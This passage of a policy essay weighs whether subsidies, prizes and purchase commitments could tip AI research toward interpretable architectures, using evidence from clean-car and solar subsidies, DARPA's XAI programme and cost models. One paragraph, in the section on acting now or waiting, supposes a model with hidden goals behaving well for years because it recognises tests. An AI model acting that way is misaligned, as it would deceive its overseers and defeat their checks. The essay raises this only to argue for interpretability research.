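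Slower economic growth hardly changes this result. If higher fuel taxes cut growth in income per person by a quarter of a percentage point a year, clean technology catches up in 2022 instead of 2020.

The price increase in the simulation is permanent, so the simulation doesn't show that a temporary policy is enough. The estimate for clean patents also depends on the method. When the data start in 1991 instead of 1986, the preferred method gives almost the same response, but the alternative gives a response close to zero. The researchers argue that the alternative needs a long record of earlier patents, and most clean patents were recent.

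Aghion and colleagues found that public spending on clean transport research had no detectable effect on clean patents. Their explanation is that most of the money went to energy efficiency. When they separated patents for more efficient combustion engines from the rest, they found that a 10% increase in spending raised these by about 0.8%. The spending therefore encouraged improvements to the incumbent technology. Funding for "interpretability" could also end up supporting the incumbent technology, since most interpretability researchers work on opaque models and could easily absorb the money.

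### Subsidies for solar panels

Governments spent heavily on solar power while it was still expensive. Some paid people to buy panels, and others paid companies to make panels or do research.

Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, studies the payments to buyers using data from 2010 to 2015 on 15 manufacturers that made about 70% of the world's conventional panels. He measures innovation by the percentage of sunlight that a firm's panels turn into electricity. A more efficient panel needs less material for the same power, so it is cheaper to make. He uses sales, prices and the timing of improvements to estimate how buyers respond to subsidies and what firms pay for each improvement, which is about $109 million. He then simulates the industry without subsidies.

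Without subsidies, buyers would have bought 51% less solar capacity even if production costs had fallen as they did. But costs would have fallen less, because firms that sell fewer panels have less reason to improve them. Allowing for this, sales would have been 78% lower, and prices would have fallen only about a third as much.

The second estimate relies on a large extrapolation, which Gerarden calls "somewhat speculative". Better efficiency explains only 3% to 32% of the fall in production costs, and he assumes that subsidies reduced all the other costs in the same proportion. With this extrapolation, allowing for innovation more than doubles the estimated benefits of the subsidies. If subsidies reduced costs only through efficiency, it adds 4%. It is therefore fairly certain that the subsidies increased panel sales, but less certain how much of the fall in price they caused.

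Sales of solar panels fell where governments cut the subsidies. Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, and as it lowered that price after mid-2012, panel sales dropped even though panels were still getting cheaper. The same thing happened in Japan in 2015. The data end that year, so they don't show whether either market recovered.

German subsidies made solar manufacturers innovate, and an estimated 86% of the extra panels sold because of that innovation went to buyers outside Germany. The German market shrank, but the improvements lasted, and buyers in other countries could still get cheaper panels. A funder of interpretable AI might also leave behind better models even if customers went elsewhere. But other governments were still subsidising solar power, so the growth of the world market doesn't show that solar panels had passed a tipping threshold by then.

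The best evidence on payments to producers and researchers comes from China, where city governments set much of industrial policy. Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Ray of Hope*, read every Chinese regulation on solar power and found 78 city subsidies. Hefei, for example, paid 12% of the cost of a new production line. By 2020, 43 of 358 cities had introduced at least one subsidy. The researchers compared each group of these cities with an average of cities that never had one, weighted so that both had followed the same trend before the subsidies began.

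After a city introduced a subsidy, its solar firms filed about 64% more patents, or 8.4 more a year in an average city. The increase lasted for at least 13 years. The result is similar when the researchers give more weight to patents that later inventors cited, so the increase wasn't just paperwork. Announcements and exhortations that came without money had no effect on anything the researchers measured.

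Subsidies for production more than doubled local patenting, and a combination of production and research subsidies nearly tripled it. Subsidies for installing panels had no significant effect on local patents. This is consistent with Gerarden, because people in a Chinese city can buy panels made elsewhere, which benefits manufacturers outside the city. Using a model of the whole country that allows for such effects, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that the city subsidies explain 40% to 50% of the changes in solar innovation, prices and revenues, and that research subsidies gave the most benefit for the money. The last estimate depends heavily on the model, because no city subsidised research without also subsidising production.

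The thirteen-year result shows that subsidies keep working for a long time. It doesn't show whether research continues without them, because the researchers couldn't reliably tell when subsidies ended, and nearly all the cities that introduced one reported still having one in 2020.

It is also unclear whether the subsidies drew researchers away from other work. The number of solar firms rose by about 21%, and the firms' patents outside solar power didn't fall. Much of the new research seems to have come from new firms and from existing firms expanding. That is the less favourable case in the tipping model, because the rival technology keeps improving at its old pace.

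The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues in *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation in the Global Solar* (2020) that China's solar subsidies made standard panels so cheap that they undermined promising alternatives. By Gerarden's count, one family of silicon panels made up about 88% of world production from 2010 to 2015. However, Andres (2022) studied 4,632 European solar firms and found that those facing more Chinese imports innovated more. A subsidy can increase innovation in a field while still narrowing it to one design. If a subsidy for interpretable AI rewarded sales of any model with a concept layer, it might undermine sparse networks in the same way.

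### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The closest precedent in AI is DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme. According to XAITK, a collection of tools from the programme, DARPA conceived XAI in 2015 and funded university and company teams from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to produce AI systems that people could understand, with little loss of performance, so it was trying to close something like the productivity gap between interpretable and opaque models.

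*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a progress report by the programme's manager, lists the questions a user should be able to answer about a system, such as when it will fail and how to correct an error. The programme paid some teams to develop models that are easier to explain and interfaces for presenting the explanations, and paid others to study the psychology of explanation. It also paid for projects that tested the results on data analysis and the control of autonomous systems.

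Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the goal as systems that users can understand and "appropriately" trust. This was a broader aim than building interpretable architectures, because a team might achieve it by clearly explaining an opaque model's output without changing the architecture.

Two of the awards indicate the programme's scale. Charles River Analytics, which led a team with two universities and another firm, received a four-year contract worth close to $8 million for work on causal models that explain what a system has learned. Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) reports a four-year award of $808,450 for research on how people reason about explanations.

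If there had been ten contracts of $8 million over four years, the programme would have spent $20 million a year, enough for about 80 researchers at $250,000 each. In the tipping model, the gap never closes unless more than half of all researchers move to the lagging technology, and many thousands were working on neural networks at the time. The programme also did nothing to change the market, so a company that built an interpretable model with DARPA's money still had to sell it against opaque ones at full cost.

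Meanwhile, the opaque models that interpretable designs had to match were improving very fast. If the computation used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, as the estimate quoted earlier suggests, it grew about 250-fold over the programme's four years. An interpretable design that matched the best opaque model of 2017 would have been badly out of date by 2021.

Interpretable architectures don't seem to have become much more common after the programme ended. Delaney and colleagues counted AI companies' safety papers from January 2022 onward and found far more on reverse-engineering trained networks than on safety by design. The sparse and concept-based language models described earlier appeared in 2025 and 2026. People DARPA funded may have influenced these models, but this is hard to trace, and the companies that built them had their own reasons for doing so.

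Someone who believes in tipping thresholds would have expected a programme of this size to leave no lasting change in the direction of research, and so would someone who thinks subsidies never change much. The programme is therefore almost no help in deciding between these views, and it does not show that subsidies for interpretable AI are ineffective. It does show that a government can spend several years and millions of dollars on explainable AI without coming near the scale at which the threshold theory predicts tipping.

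### Whether the research would have happened anyway

Sceptics of technology subsidies argue that they mostly pay people for what they were going to do anyway. A carmaker that already planned an electric model will accept a grant for it, and the government will count the car as a success. Rising sales or patents don't refute this objection, because both might have risen without the subsidy.

Some careful studies support the sceptics. Bradt models the market for installing solar panels in California and finds that a state subsidy for consumers increased adoption by only 4%. Yet the subsidy had a good economic justification, because installation gets cheaper as installers gain experience, and some of what they learn spreads to their competitors.

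*Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2023) follows 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012, using records of which industries buy from one another and cite one another's patents. Hötte finds no support for the idea that demand drives innovation, which would have led industries with growing markets to file more patents. Innovation in an industry tends to follow advances in the industries whose patents it draws on. This counts against subsidizing the use of interpretable AI in the hope that research will follow, but not against subsidizing the research itself. Hötte also finds that innovation depends so strongly on past innovation that it appears to have increasing returns, which a tipping subsidy needs.

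Several studies meet the sceptics' objection by comparing what happened with a good estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The car study compares firms exposed to different fuel prices in the same year, and the Chinese study compares cities that had been on the same trend. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a third example, from the European carbon market, a scheme that since 2005 has made large industrial plants pay for their emissions. The scheme covers a steel plant only if the plant can produce more than 2.5 tonnes an hour, so one company may be regulated while an otherwise similar one is not. Calel and Dechezleprêtre matched such companies and found that the scheme led the regulated ones to file about 30% more low-carbon patents.

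I don't think the strong form of the objection holds, because money and prices do change what companies research, sometimes by a lot. The weaker form still matters because the size of the effect varies so much between policies. California's subsidy changed adoption by 4%, while Gerarden estimates that subsidies worldwide accounted for half of sales or more. This may be partly because removing California's program would have left many others in place.

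A funder can allow for this by counting only the additional research. If a subsidy pays for $100 million of research and companies would have funded $60 million of it themselves, it adds only $40 million, so each additional dollar of research costs the funder $2.50. The waste might be fairly small for interpretable architectures, because companies do little of this work now. It would be larger for post-hoc tools, which every frontier lab already develops. It would also grow if the subsidy succeeded, because companies near the tipping threshold would soon have invested without the subsidy.

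### How far the comparison with AI goes

The studies of energy and cars suggest that a large subsidy would draw researchers into interpretable AI, probably within a few years. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report that much of the response to higher energy prices comes within five years. AI researchers may respond even faster because they don't have to build factories first.

Catching up took 15 years in the car simulation, even with fuel 40% more expensive and a rival that was improving slowly. Aghion and colleagues cite estimates that the horsepower of American passenger cars rose by 80% between 1980 and 2004, or about 2.5% a year, while their fuel efficiency rose by only 6.5% in total. An electric car 15 years behind on performance was therefore not hopelessly behind, but a language model even two years behind may be unsellable for many uses. Interpretable models may improve just as quickly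 as opaque ones if they can use the same advances. But nothing in the history of cars or solar panels shows that a subsidised technology can overtake a rival that improves at anything like the speed of AI.

Energy technologies are also much easier to measure. Anyone with the right equipment can check what percentage of sunlight a panel converts, and a government can levy a fuel tax by counting litres sold. A government could pay for solar power without knowing which firm had the best idea, because every firm was selling the same thing. Interpretability has no comparable unit. The Chinese city of Guilin offered firms 10,000 yuan for becoming certified as research centres, and a careless subsidy for interpretable AI could easily pay for something similar.

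Patents are also a poor guide to AI research, since much of it appears in papers and code or stays secret. Repeating the car study for AI would require another way to count inventions. It would also require companies that face different prices for opaque models, but at present they all face roughly the same prices.

The most important gap in the evidence is what happens after a subsidy ends. A funder of interpretable AI could help fill it by ending payments to a few randomly chosen laboratories a year or two early. If those laboratories went back to opaque models, the funder would learn, before ending the subsidy for everyone else, that interpretable research still depended on it.

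## How large and how long the subsidy would have to be

The fifth premise is that somebody could afford to push interpretable AI past the tipping threshold. There is no close precedent, so we have to test this with arithmetic. For general-purpose AI, the formulas usually give costs of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than anyone now spends on interpretability. Tipping a specialised market with a small gap, such as medical imaging, might cost tens of millions a year.

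### Multiples for today's designs

The reported slowdowns and computing costs are roughly 1.15 for tensor-transformers, 10 for ParityTransformers and at least 100 for weight-sparse transformers. If we treat these ratios as productivity gaps and set α to 1/3, the required multiples are:

| Gap, G | S at ε = 3 | Funder's share of research income | S at ε = 10 | Funder's share of research income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
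| 1.15 | 1.2 | 17% | 2.3 | 57% |
| 10 | 22 | 95% | 1 million | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 460 | 99.8% | 1 trillion | Nearly 100% |

Even the trillionfold multiple adds little to the funder's cost, because the funder only tops up researchers' market income to what they would earn working on opaque AI. At a gap of 100, the cost per researcher is therefore almost the same at both elasticities.

The multiples also depend on what the ratios measure. If they compare only computing costs, and computing is a third of total cost, each multiple in the table shrinks to its cube root. A tenfold computing cost would then require a multiple of 4.6 at ε = 3 and 1,000 at ε = 10.

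The table leaves out the factor for improvements within a single period, which hardly mattered at 2% growth a year. The exact formula in Acemoglu and colleagues is

$$S>f^{(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)-1}\,G^{(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}$$

where $f$ is the factor by which the leading technology improves in one period. A period is the time for which an inventor profits from an improvement before others can use it freely. For AI, this may be around half a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that tracks AI trends, the best open-weight model on tests of cyber capabilities is 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones.

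Suppose opaque AI becomes three times as productive every year, so $f$ is about 1.7. The extra factor is then 1.2 at ε = 3, which raises the multiple for a tenfold gap from 22 to 26. At ε = 10, the extra factor is nearly 16. Interpretable AI would also have to get further ahead before the subsidy could end, by about 15% at ε = 3 and 58% at ε = 10.

Fast progress also makes coordination more valuable. With a gap of 15% and ε = 10, a researcher who expects everyone else to stay with opaque AI needs a multiple of about 36 to leave. If she expects everyone else to switch with her, she needs no subsidy, because together they would overtake opaque AI within the half-year. When the gap is small, a joint commitment by the leading labs might therefore replace most of the subsidy.

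### When the opaque frontier keeps moving

The basic model assumes that opaque AI stops improving once its researchers leave. If some of them stay, or newcomers replace them, the duration is

$$D=\frac{\ln G}{\ln a_c-\ln a_d}$$

where $a_c$ and $a_d$ are the factors by which interpretable and opaque AI improve each year. If interpretable AI improves fourfold a year and opaque AI threefold, a gap of 10 closes in 8 years and a gap of 100 in 16. If interpretable AI improves only 3.3-fold, the same gaps take 24 and 48 years. At threefold, they never close, and no subsidy of finite length tips the market.

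This formula gives the same subsidy length whether it uses computing costs or productivity. Converting computing costs into productivity multiplies the logarithms of the gap and of both growth factors by the same number, which cancels. The length of the subsidy is therefore less sensitive to assumptions about costs than its size is.

Estimates of how fast opaque AI improves vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measures the cost of running models, and finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes a roughly threefold annual fall to better algorithms.

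Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year for training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The range is wide partly because companies rarely publish how much computation they use. The data are also noisy. Direct comparisons of models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) imply anything from twofold to 400-fold a year, and the paper calls this method unreliable.

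An interpretable model with a tenfold gap is one year behind if AI improves tenfold a year, and about two years behind if AI improves threefold a year. Faster progress can therefore shorten the subsidy, provided it speeds up research on interpretable and other AI in the same proportion.

Much of the measured progress might also carry over to interpretable models. Epoch AI attributes a large part of it to better training data, which a developer could use for a ParityTransformer as easily as for an opaque model. Such improvements raise both growth rates equally, so they don't change the difference between them. A funder needs to know how fast the methods that interpretable models can't use are improving, and nobody has measured that.

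A gap can also widen without new ideas if opaque models gain more from extra computation, as transformers did compared with LSTMs, an older design for processing text. Epoch AI describes experiments in which transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at one level of computation and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the computation used for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If a gap between opaque and interpretable AI grew with computation as the LSTM's did, it would nearly double every year, and a subsidy would have to offset that growth before it could narrow the gap.

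A design's training penalty can also shrink as models get larger. The ParityTransformer's developers built two models, and the penalty was smaller for the larger one. A funder should therefore test a design at several sizes before committing to it, because how the penalty changes with size may matter more than the penalty at any one size.

Progress in architecture is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A single discovery of that size could end the need for a subsidy years early, or make every existing interpretable design obsolete. The formula's smooth growth rates are averages over a history with very few such jumps.

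### The cost in dollars

OpenAI's spending on research and development rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, TechSpot reports. The company plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. These numbers don't measure quite the same thing, but the two companies together probably spend at least $50 billion a year on research.

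To turn S into money, suppose that companies spend on research roughly what they expect to earn from it. The funder then has to cover a fraction $1-1/S$ of the cost of any research that moves. Suppose also that $50 billion of research improves a technology tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, and that progress is proportional to the share of research devoted to it. If the funder lowers the payments as the gap closes, the totals at ε = 3 are:

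| Share of research that moves | Time to close a gap of 10 | Total cost | Time to close a gap of 100 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 year | $34 billion | 2 years | $84 billion |
| 75% | 2 years | $52 billion | 4 years | $126 billion |
| 60% | 5 years | $103 billion | 10 years | $251 billion |
| 50% or less | Never | No limit | Never | No limit |

Moving all of the research is cheapest overall, because the opaque frontier then stops advancing. Moving 60% of it costs less per year but about three times as much in total. Easier substitution has surprisingly little effect on the total cost. Raising ε to 10 increases the cost of closing a tenfold gap by moving all the research from $34 billion to $46 billion, even though S starts at a million instead of 22.

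These totals are probably too low. They cover only two companies and leave out all the others, including Google and Meta. AI investors also hope to earn much more than they put in, so a company might want more than its research costs before giving up opaque frontier models. Research spending is also growing fast. If it doubled every year, as OpenAI's training budget is due to do in 2027, the five-year version would cost about $450 billion rather than $103 billion. A slow programme would spend most of its money in its later years, when researchers are most expensive.

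If the gap were 15%, the whole industry could catch up in about three weeks by the same arithmetic. No lab could change architectures that quickly, since a single large training run takes longer. If the switch took a year and the funder paid the initial rate throughout, the subsidy would cost about $8.5 billion at ε = 3 and $28 billion at ε = 10. A large government could afford that, but it would need a design that people can read and that has a gap of 15%, which tensor-transformers don't yet offer.

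Present funding is much smaller. If each of the 100 to 200 full-time researchers estimated by the *Shallow review* cost $500,000 a year including computing, the total would be $50 million to $100 million a year, nearly all of it for post-hoc methods. Public programmes such as the UK's Alignment Project have budgets in the tens of millions of pounds and cover much more than interpretable architectures.

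With $100 million a year, a funder could redirect about $105 million of research across a tenfold gap, or $590 million, just over 1% of the two companies' research, across a gap of 15%. Redirecting either amount would hardly slow opaque AI, and no gap in the table would close unless interpretable models could get most of their progress from work on opaque ones.

A subsidy is more promising in a narrower market. If companies spend $300 million a year on AI research for reading medical scans, moving all of that research to interpretable architectures would cost about $51 million in the first year, given a 15% gap and ε = 3. Existing funders could afford that, but not the $286 million required for a tenfold gap. The calculation also assumes that progress in general-purpose models doesn't carry over to medical imaging and keep improving the opaque products.

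### Ways to pay for it

Subsidies are equivalent in the model if they raise the reward for research by the same amount, but a real funder has to choose what to pay for.

Salaries are the simplest thing to subsidize, but they cover only part of the cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that researchers' pay makes up around a third of the cost of training models, and that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A researcher with a salary but no chips can't test whether sparse transformers work at scale.

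Grants of computing time solve that problem but are easier to divert. A company can use the free chips for its interpretable model and move its own chips to its opaque one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* presents a model in which a small discount for one of several competing developers can make a disaster more likely, because the developer spends much of it on racing. In the same model, a very large discount makes a disaster less likely, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. A funder with a modest budget should therefore attach grants to particular projects and check how the recipients use them.

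With a prize, the funder doesn't need to know which design will succeed. It could offer $200 million for the first model that costs at most 15% more than an opaque one and lets outsiders predict its failures from its readable parts. If nobody succeeds, the funder pays nothing. But competitors have to finance years of work themselves, so a prize suits large companies better than start-ups or universities. A badly chosen test would also reward the wrong design.

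Purchase commitments instead enlarge the market for interpretable AI. If public hospitals and agencies promised to buy only interpretable AI, raising committed buyers' share of spending from 5% to 20%, the highest multiple a funder could need would fall from 19 to 4. The government would pay only the extra price of products it needed anyway. The promise would have little effect until an interpretable product was good enough to buy, so it would probably work best after a few years of research grants.

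A government could also slow progress on opaque AI. In the earlier example, with interpretable AI improving fourfold a year, cutting opaque progress from threefold to twofold a year would close a tenfold gap in 3.3 years instead of 8. A funder would have to raise interpretable progress from fourfold to sixfold a year to get the same result. But slowing opaque AI would deprive everyone of the benefits of faster AI progress and leave developers of interpretable models with less new work to borrow from.

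Making computation more expensive for everyone is one way to do this, but it doesn't reliably improve safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* assumes that safety depends on the computation devoted to it, $X_s$, and on the model's performance, which depends on $X_p$:

$$s\propto X_s^{a}\,X_p^{-bt}$$

Here $a$ measures how much computation improves safety, $b$ measures how much it improves performance, and $t$ measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. If both uses of computation double, safety changes by a factor of $2^{a-bt}$. With $a=b=0.5$ and $t=1.5$, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16%, so making computation more expensive helps. If $t$ is instead 0.5, the odds rise by 19%, so making computation more expensive does harm. An interpretable architecture might lower $t$ by making capable models easier to check, which would weaken the case for slowing computation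 in general.

### Acting now or waiting

Delay does a lot of harm in the 2012 model because the gap between the dirty and clean technologies keeps growing. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that at ε = 10, waiting ten years to start the best climate policy does as much harm as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption, if people value the future almost as much as the present. Waiting does more harm when buyers switch easily, because improvements made to the dirty technology during the delay are then worth little once everybody has left it.

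A year's delay could matter as much for AI as decades of delay do for energy. If interpretable AI stands still for a year while opaque AI improves threefold, a gap of 10 becomes 30. The required multiple at ε = 3 then rises from 22 to 93, and a programme in which interpretable AI improves fourfold a year against threefold for opaque AI has to run for almost 12 years instead of 8. If half of the opaque progress (on a logarithmic scale) carried over to interpretable models, the delay would add two years to the programme rather than four.

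The subsidy would also delay better products at first, because a lagging technology has to catch up before it can improve what users get. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this delay by how long the economy takes to reach the output it would have reached in one period without the policy. With a tenfold gap, ε = 3, and research that improves whichever technology it works on threefold a year, their formula gives about three years, so users would wait about three years for the improvement that research on opaque architectures would have delivered in one.

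Gans gives a different reason to hesitate. In his model, nobody knows at first whether either technology is harmful, and people find out only by using it. If a technology has a prior probability μ of being harmful, and a fraction $I$ of the economy uses it without any sign of harm, the probability falls to

$$\tilde\mu=\frac{\mu(1-I)}{\mu(1-I)+(1-\mu)}$$

Suppose opaque and interpretable AI both start with a 40% probability of harm, and 90% of the economy uses opaque models while 10% uses interpretable ones. If no harm appears, the probability falls to about 6% for opaque models but only to 37.5% for interpretable ones. A subsidy for interpretable models would then move people from a technology with a good record to one they know much less about. For this reason, Gans generally prefers holding companies liable for harm over restricting a technology in advance.

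The argument fits harms that appear gradually and that a company can pay for, such as biased loan decisions, but it fits hidden goals much less well. A model could behave well for years because it recognises tests or lacks an opportunity to do damage, so a clean record would be weak evidence of what it would do later. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt the company, further liability adds no deterrence. If people can read part of a model's computation, they can look for some dangers without waiting for an accident.

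Gans also gives an example of the harm waiting can do. Heavy-water nuclear reactors initially had lower running costs than light-water ones and were probably safer. But light-water reactors were chosen for submarines, private companies developed them further, and they became the standard before people understood their dangers well enough to reconsider.

No budget exists for a full tipping subsidy of $34 billion now, so the realistic early step is a smaller programme that keeps interpretable designs close to the frontier and measures how much they can borrow from it. In the example above, if the programme kept a tenfold gap from growing to a hundredfold, it would cut the eventual cost of moving the whole industry by about $50 billion. The funder could also stop if the designs turned out not to be readable at scale.

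### When AI does the research

AI systems already do some of the research that a subsidy is meant to redirect, which could change the growth rates of both technologies. If automation doubled both logarithmic growth rates, interpretable systems would improve 16-fold a year instead of fourfold, opaque systems would improve ninefold instead of threefold, and a tenfold gap would close in 4 years instead of 8. But the result depends heavily on which technology gains more. If automation raised the logarithmic rate by 50% for opaque systems and only 20% for interpretable ones, closing the same gap would take almost 150 years.

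Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. That would favour opaque AI, since interpretable AI depends more on new architectures. Some of these gains may run out quickly. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip. The best opaque models might then pull ahead for a year or two before their progress slows again.

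Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a way to estimate how much the difference could matter. He models research as many tasks that all have to get done, some by AI and the rest only by people. However cheap AI labour becomes, the remaining human tasks limit the total. If AI can do a fraction $q$ of the tasks, research can rise to at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-q}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

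times what people could do alone, where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the maximum is about 6 if AI can do half of the tasks and 62 if it can do 80%.

Suppose AI can do 80% of the research on opaque models but only half of the research on interpretable ones, because people still have to judge whether they understand the result. Each human researcher could then achieve up to ten times as much on opaque AI. A subsidy that doubled the number of people working on interpretable AI would make little difference. Paying to automate the judging would be more useful, for instance by having AI agents predict a model's failures from its readable parts and checking whether the predictions come true.

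Automation also makes research easier to redirect. AI agents have no careers to protect and need no retraining, so anyone who pays for the computation can switch them from opaque to sparse transformers in an afternoon. This favours computing grants over salaries. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month. The best agents are themselves opaque models, so each advance in opaque AI could also speed up interpretable research, provided outsiders can use the new models. If companies keep their strongest models for their own projects, the advances will mainly speed up work on opaque AI.

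The hardest case for a funder is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI improves AI ever faster without more chips or people. Tadepalli finds one in 49% of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast AI research becomes more efficient, and a funder needs that same rate for the duration formula. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15% to start such an acceleration. The gain since coding agents appeared has been about 9% per point, though it seems to be rising.

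If an acceleration began while interpretable AI was still behind, an eight-year subsidy would help little, because the important models would already exist. A funder who thinks this is likely should care less about permanent tipping and more about having an interpretable model of any kind ready in the next few years.

### Firms in other countries

A subsidy in one country leaves companies elsewhere free to continue with opaque AI. How much this matters depends on their share of the world's research. Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimate that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If research were proportional to revenue and everyone else switched to interpretable models, about 9% of research would remain on opaque models, and closing a tenfold gap would take 1.2 years instead of one.

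That probably understates the problem, since Chinese models are closer to the frontier than their revenue suggests. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from MIRI, an AI safety institute, estimates that the computation needed to match a level of capability somebody else has already reached falls about 60-fold a year. Foreign companies with small budgets could therefore keep opaque AI near the frontier for some time after the leading American labs had stopped building it.

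The same low cost of catching up would help interpretable models while they were behind. With that cost falling 60-fold a year, an interpretable design with a hundredfold disadvantage could match today's opaque models in a little over a year. By then the best opaque models would have improved, and interpretable models would need discoveries of their own to surpass them.

If the subsidy succeeded, foreign companies would have a commercial reason to follow. An interpretable model that was better value would attract customers everywhere, and companies could copy any methods that the funder had required its recipients to publish. A law that slowed the development of opaque frontier models would instead let companies abroad gain customers by ignoring it. A country acting alone therefore has a stronger case for subsidies and purchase commitments than for restrictions.

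Foreign competition would do the most damage midway through the programme, when interpretable models still cost more and domestic opaque models have stopped improving. Buyers who switch easily would import opaque models, reducing the revenue meant to replace the subsidy. If the subsidising countries did 60% of the world's research, the tenfold gap would take five years to close, and at 50% it would never close. For the general-purpose market, the funder would therefore need most of the world's leading AI companies to take part, however large its budget.
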